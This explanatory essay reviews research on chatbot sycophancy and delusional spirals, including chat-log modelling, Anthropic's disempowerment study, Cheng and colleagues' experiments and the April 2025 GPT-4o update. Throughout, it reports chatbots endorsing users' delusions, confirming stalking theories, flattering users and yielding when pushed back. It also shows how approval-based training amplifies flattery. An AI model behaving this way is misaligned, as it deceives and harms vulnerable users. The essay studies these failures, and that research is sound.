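Averaged over the logs, however, the chatbot's estimated influence was larger. At a typical moment, its earlier messages added 0.38 to the log-odds of the user's next message, while the user's added 0.24 to the chatbot's. One reason is that the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users, so they sent more impulses. The confidence intervals overlap, so the averages don't establish which influence was really larger.

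### Why the chatbot's own messages had the largest influence

Of all the pathways, the chatbots' influence on themselves had by far the highest average, at 1.09 log-odds. Users' influence on themselves averaged 0.39. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier endorsements had multiplied the odds of another endorsement by more than seven. This was true of only 2.8% of users' messages. Once a chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high. Its level at one message still predicted its level 17 chatbot messages later, compared with 10 messages for users' influence on themselves.

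Per message, however, the two kinds of self-influence were not very different. One endorsement by a chatbot had a total effect of 4.0 on its later messages, and one by a user had a total effect of 3.0 on the user's own. Much of the difference between the averages comes from how often chatbots endorsed delusions. Their replies may also be longer than users' messages, which would make each one more likely to contain a delusional sentence. If the researchers had labelled sentences instead of messages, the gap might have been smaller.

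The finding still matters for how chatbots are tested. Most tests simulate a deluded user and check how the chatbot responds. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion, since some bad replies are inevitable with billions of messages a week. Laboratory experiments that replaced models' earlier replies independently support taking self-influence seriously, although they used ordinary tasks.

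### Testing a one-way model

To test the rival view, the researchers refitted the equations without the AI-to-human pathway, so that the chatbot could repeat a user's delusions but its replies had no effect on what the user wrote next. The full version fitted the logs significantly better (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

With so many messages, even a small improvement would be highly statistically significant. The two versions differ only in how they predict the users' 180,921 messages, and the full version gave what users actually did a probability about 0.8% higher per message, on average. Most messages don't endorse a delusion and are easy for either version to predict, which leaves little room for improvement. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the chatbots' messages contained some additional information about what users would write next, but it doesn't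 show that the chatbots' messages explained much of what users wrote.

This result counts against a simple version of the rival view, in which only a user's own earlier messages matter. Someone who holds a more careful version could accept the result but dispute what it means.

### From prediction to cause

Economists use the term *Granger causality* when one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. The name is misleading because a third factor may drive both series. For example, a falling barometer helps predict rain, but holding its needle in place wouldn't prevent the rain.

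In these logs, the third factor could be the subject of the conversation. A participant might have used ChatGPT for recipes in one conversation and for a theory of cosmic consciousness in another. The first delusional message is then mostly a sign of which kind of conversation it is, and both parties are likely to write more such messages whether or not they influence each other. The statistical model gives each participant the same baseline in every conversation, so it can only attribute the difference between conversations to the four pathways, which could make all four estimates too high.

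The researchers could check this by giving each conversation its own baseline. If the AI-to-human influence then almost disappeared, the rival view would have much more support. If it stayed about the same, differences between conversations would no longer be a plausible explanation for it.

The baseline also stays fixed over months. Suppose a participant fell ill in March and recovered in June. While ill, they would endorse more delusions in every conversation, and the chatbot would have more delusions to agree with. The illness could then look like mutual influence even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it.

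The AI-to-self estimate may be too high because the labels miss some of the ways users encourage a chatbot. A user who writes "Go on" is asking for more of the same, but the message doesn't endorse anything, so it adds nothing to the human-to-AI total. The equations then attribute the next delusional reply to the chatbot's influence on itself.

Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment that deliberately produced such episodes would be unethical. The logs might allow a safer test. Chance plays a part in how a chatbot words each reply, so researchers could give the same context to the same version of the chatbot many times and estimate how likely it was to endorse the delusion. Among moments when endorsement was about equally likely, they could then compare those where the chatbot endorsed the delusion with those where it didn't. A hidden illness couldn't explain a difference in what users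 wrote next, because a user's mood can affect the chatbot's reply only through the text. The test would need the exact version of the chatbot and everything in its context, including instructions and stored notes that users can't see, so it would probably require the company's help.

Moore told Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*), and the evidence so far fits that wording. The logs give some evidence that chatbots helped sustain delusions from one message to the next. They give much less evidence about whether these people would have become deluded without a chatbot, because an influence that fades within a few turns can't explain how a belief first arose or why it lasted for months.

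### People who were harmed

All 19 participants had delusional conversations and were able and willing to share the logs. In each case, the participant or their relatives believed that a chatbot had harmed the participant. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions.

Like Brooks's story, the logs therefore can't show how common such episodes are. The strengths of the pathways may also differ in other people. Users who are easily influenced by a chatbot may be more likely to come to harm, so the AI-to-human estimate could be too high for users in general. It could also be too low for some people, because participants who were already certain of a delusion couldn't become much more certain, and the chatbot's replies might have affected them less than someone who was still unsure.

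The strength of the human-to-AI pathway also varied between participants, with an average of 5.68 and a standard deviation of 2.39, and with only 19 people even this spread is uncertain. Ten participants mainly used GPT-4o and one mainly used GPT-5, but the researchers couldn't identify the main chatbot for the other eight. A newer chatbot might be less likely to repeat its own mistakes or to adopt a user's. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

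### Mistakes in the labels

When the program labelled a user's message as endorsing a delusion, the majority of human raters agreed in 8 of 12 cases, compared with 9 of 12 for chatbot messages. The statistical model assumes that every label is correct, so its confidence intervals are narrower than they should be.

If the mistakes were random, they would weaken the measured connection between one message and the next, and the true influences would be stronger than the estimates. But the mistakes may not be random, because the program was given the three preceding messages along with each message it labeled. Suppose the chatbot writes that the hospital's parking permit proves there is a plot, and the nurse replies, "That makes sense of a lot." She could be agreeing or being polite, but the program might label her reply delusional because of the message before it. Many such labels would make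 the chatbot appear to influence the user.

The researchers instructed the program to use earlier messages only to clarify the meaning of the message it was labeling, and some messages make no sense without earlier ones. The researchers could still relabel a sample with the chatbot's previous message removed, to see how many labels change.

The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A user might doubt a theory for a week but keep writing as if it were true because they enjoyed the conversation. The labels don't measure intensity either. "I may have found something physicists missed" and a claim to be a god would each add 1 to the total if both counted as delusional.

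### Replies that disagree

In the equations, a reply that explains why there is no plot adds nothing to the chance that the nurse's next message will endorse the delusion, and neither does an unrelated reply, such as a soup recipe. After three delusional messages from her and two endorsements from the chatbot, a third endorsement would make that chance 40%. If the chatbot contradicted her or changed the subject instead, the chance would be 29%.

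If contradicting her works better than changing the subject, the true figure after a good correction might be well below 29%, and the chatbot would be able to help more than the estimates suggest. If contradiction makes her defend the plot more firmly, the figure could be above 29%, and training chatbots to contradict delusions bluntly might do harm. Brooks's case supports both possibilities, since Gemini's doubts eventually persuaded him but his brother's doubts did not.

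Mehta and colleagues suggest studying refusals and corrections in later work. The logs already contain the data for this, since the chatbots sometimes disagreed with users. Labeling disagreement separately, and estimating the strength and half-life of its effect, would show whether users' next messages became less delusional. It could also show whether any effect lasted longer than a turn or two.

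## How often distortion occurs in ordinary use, and why users rate it well

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often chatbots might distort people's thinking in ordinary use, using a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe distortion of the user's beliefs was possible in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, making it the most common severe problem the study looked for. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models classified the conversations.

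### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation *disempowers* people if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Suppose the nurse asks Claude about the city hospital. If Claude confirms her suspicion of a plot, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her that a good daughter would stay, and she accepts this without thinking it over, it may distort her value judgement. If it writes a bitter letter to the hospital and she sends it unedited, it may distort her actions.

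A transcript rarely shows what a user values or whether they sent a message, so the researchers rated the *potential* for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, while confirming a delusion is severe. They used a separate label, *actualised*, for conversations with signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message.

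The analysis had four steps, which spared the researchers from reading private conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger one, rated each remaining conversation on every scale.
3. Opus also described what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

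### How common it was

The first three columns of figures come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last follows from percentages in the paper.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

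The figures in the severe column aren't directly comparable because the threshold for "severe" differs by category. One confident confirmation of a dangerous delusion can count as severe, but distortion of actions counts only if a user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm only in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Among these, they found such signs in about 10% of those about beliefs and 2% of those about actions. The true shares may be higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

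Averages over all conversations also hide large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. Software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, had a rate below 1%. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it gave the same replies on each topic.

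Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people use that chatbot as they use Claude and that it responds as Claude does.

### Can Claude judge Claude?

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the study's seven scales, three for distortion and four for risk factors. Opus chose the same level as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though the second standard is not demanding on a four-level scale.

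Fifty conversations are also far too few to check a rare category. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations severe for beliefs, or 1% of those it rated. If Opus had wrongly rated just 1 in 200 of the non-severe conversations as severe, almost half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of this size would probably not reveal it. In a separate test, the first filter made the opposite error, throwing out about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

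The grader was also a Claude model, so it may have rated replies typical of Claude models as reasonable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a low figure. But the company published unflattering results, and the researchers released their prompts so that others could run the same analysis on other chatbots. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### What went with higher risk

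The four risk factors were a user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and *authority projection*, which means deferring to it as a superior. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. The other three were rarer at that level, ranging from 1 in 1,200 for attachment to 1 in 3,900 for authority projection. Distortion and signs of actual harm generally became more likely as each factor became more severe.

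This doesn't show that the factors caused the distortion. Opus rated both from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored high on everything. The authority scale also picked up some cases with the roles reversed, in which users had told the chatbot to call them "Master".

The summaries show that when beliefs were at risk, the chatbot had usually agreed too readily. Outright invention was rare, so a chatbot that never made anything up would still have caused most of the problem. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. In one group of conversations, people began by suspecting that someone was watching them and moved on to elaborate accounts of organised stalking, while Claude wrote things like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In most conversations of this kind, the potential for distortion grew over time, as you would expect from a feedback loop.

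When users sought value judgements or help with actions, by contrast, the potential for distortion usually stayed level throughout the conversation. Users asked whether a partner was toxic, or what to text next, and then returned with another question of the same kind. Some kept asking for scripts over 50 to 100 exchanges, and the chatbot wrote romantic messages with emojis and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. These people may have relied on the chatbot a great deal, but there is less sign that each reply changed what they asked for next.

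Relying on an AI isn't always a loss, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. If a nurse has already decided to turn down a job offer and wants a polite letter by noon, a finished draft serves her values well. If she hasn't decided, the same draft could let her skip thinking the decision through, and the transcript might look identical.

### An increase that is hard to explain

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

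Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the rise took months, and a change in the model's behaviour should have appeared at once. Personal topics became more common, but this can't be the whole explanation, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot. The rise may also reflect only a change in who left ratings. As models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings about broken code, and personal conversations would have made up more of the remaining rated conversations.

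### Thumbs-up now, regret later

In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics.

When there were signs of actual harm, approval fell well below average if users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements and then regretted it, but stayed above average if they had adopted a false belief. This makes sense because someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a plot thinks the chatbot helped uncover it. User ratings are therefore least informative about harm that users can't see.

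The comparison has two weaknesses. People who rate replies differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. An experiment can address the second weakness by giving similar people different replies and comparing their ratings.

### Told that they were right, or that they were wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). They also report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

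An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the details behind a very similar figure of 50%. The researchers put three sets of messages to the models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7:

- On 3,027 requests for general advice, the human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 47% higher, which the chart's labels suggest means percentage points.
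- On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.
- On more than 6,000 statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or irresponsible, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

For the first and third sets, these rates count only replies that clearly took a side. For the requests for advice, that left a median of 885 replies per model, less than a third of the total. Including the vaguer replies changed the numbers but not the pattern. The human standard is also debatable, since strangers on Reddit can be blunter than a friend. In addition, the models had to answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict.

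The earlier version describes two of the experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the people the AI supported with those it criticised.

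| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair things (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair things by asking participants whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters, or change something about themselves. That willingness may have dropped partly because the supportive AI mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. If the nurse complains that her sister never visits their father, and the AI discusses only the nurse's exhaustion, nothing in the reply prompts her to wonder what keeps her sister away.

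The effects are real, but the study compared two extremes. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat every participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even if they had done little wrong. No group talked to a balanced AI or to none, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from support making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them more contrite. Participants also reported what they intended to do, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone apologised.

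The same problem affects the finding that people prefer a flattering AI. Most people would rather talk to someone who defends them than to someone who condemns them whatever they say. Surprisingly, participants rated the critical AI's replies only slightly lower than the flattering AI's, which suggests that a fair and tactful critic might lose very little approval.

Participants in both groups described their AI as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Users who can't tell an AI's support from an impartial judgment have no reason to rate the AI lower for it.

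### From approval to behaviour

A company can train a model on people's approval, which gives users as a group an influence that lasts beyond any one session. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The company trains a second program, called a *reward model* (or preference model), to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model.

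The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose people choose a flattering reply over an equally useful plain one 55% of the time. The formula then puts the flattering reply's score higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.20 ÷ β). Here is the result for a chatbot that flatters in 20% of replies before training:

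| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

These invented numbers show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, a network similarly turned a slight human bias into a large one. In practice, a flattering reply often differs from a plain one in other ways, and raters may mark it down for being vague or wrong. Companies also train chatbots on other material, including examples based on written principles.

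Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models favoured distortion. They wrote 360 conversations that invited distortion, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. If the reward model favoured distortion, the share of distorting replies among those selected should have risen as the sets grew. The share hardly changed in either direction, which means this reward model didn't push Claude towards distortion but wouldn't have trained it out either.

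The test sometimes counted very mild replies as distorting. In one example, a tired user with a report due, who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., asks the AI to decide for them. Both replies recommend eating first and then returning to the report. The test counted the brisk reply as distorting and the other as safe, largely because the other added that the user knew their own situation best. The reward model scored the brisk reply 0.838 and the other −0.139, which under the formula above would mean that 73% of people prefer the brisk one. They might be right, since being told to eat lunch takes little away from anyone's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that their grader was noisy.

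### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

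In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It said that for this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Claude ratings have the same weakness, since users rate advice before finding out what it leads to.

It also helps explain how a company could release such a model without noticing. A trial that asks which version users like better relies on the same approval that shaped the update, so an overly agreeable model should do well in it. Catching the problem requires a test whose right answers don't depend on the user's opinion, such as a set of conflicts where the user is clearly at fault. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even three days was long enough for the update to reach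 many of them.

OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions. But withdrawing the update only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and earlier versions also flattered people. The supportive replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts came from the November 2024 version, which had sided with the writers without being told to. Allan Brooks's conversations about pi began eight days after OpenAI started withdrawing the update.

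### What has changed since

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026, gives the most detailed recent figures from a developer. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for instance by praising an idea more than it deserved or dropping a sound objection.

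The study found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Part of this difference follows from the definition of sycophancy, which includes giving way when challenged, something that can only happen if a user pushes back. Still, the result fits the laboratory tests in which users kept objecting to a correct answer.

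Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for the newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This prevents users' approval from affecting the grades, but makes the grades depend on how Claude interprets the principles.

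Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new models' own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier text. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks because Anthropic chose conversations that had gone badly with older models. Some had probably gone badly by chance, so even an unchanged model would do better on some of them at a second attempt. Many other things also changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice conversations caused the difference.

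*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of OpenAI's models by Kirgis and colleagues, covers more than 1,000 conversation turns with ChatGPT. GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o, escalated less, and referred people to outside help more appropriately, but it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Both companies have since released newer models, though sycophancy was still common among recent models in the deliberately difficult FIGS tests.

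Kirgis and colleagues also found that results differed between the ChatGPT website and the API, which programmers use to connect to a model. Results also changed over the course of a conversation and between tests of the "same" model at different times. Most of the model tests in earlier sections used an API because it lets researchers run thousands of conversations automatically. Someone who types the same words into the ChatGPT website may get a more careful answer or a less careful one.
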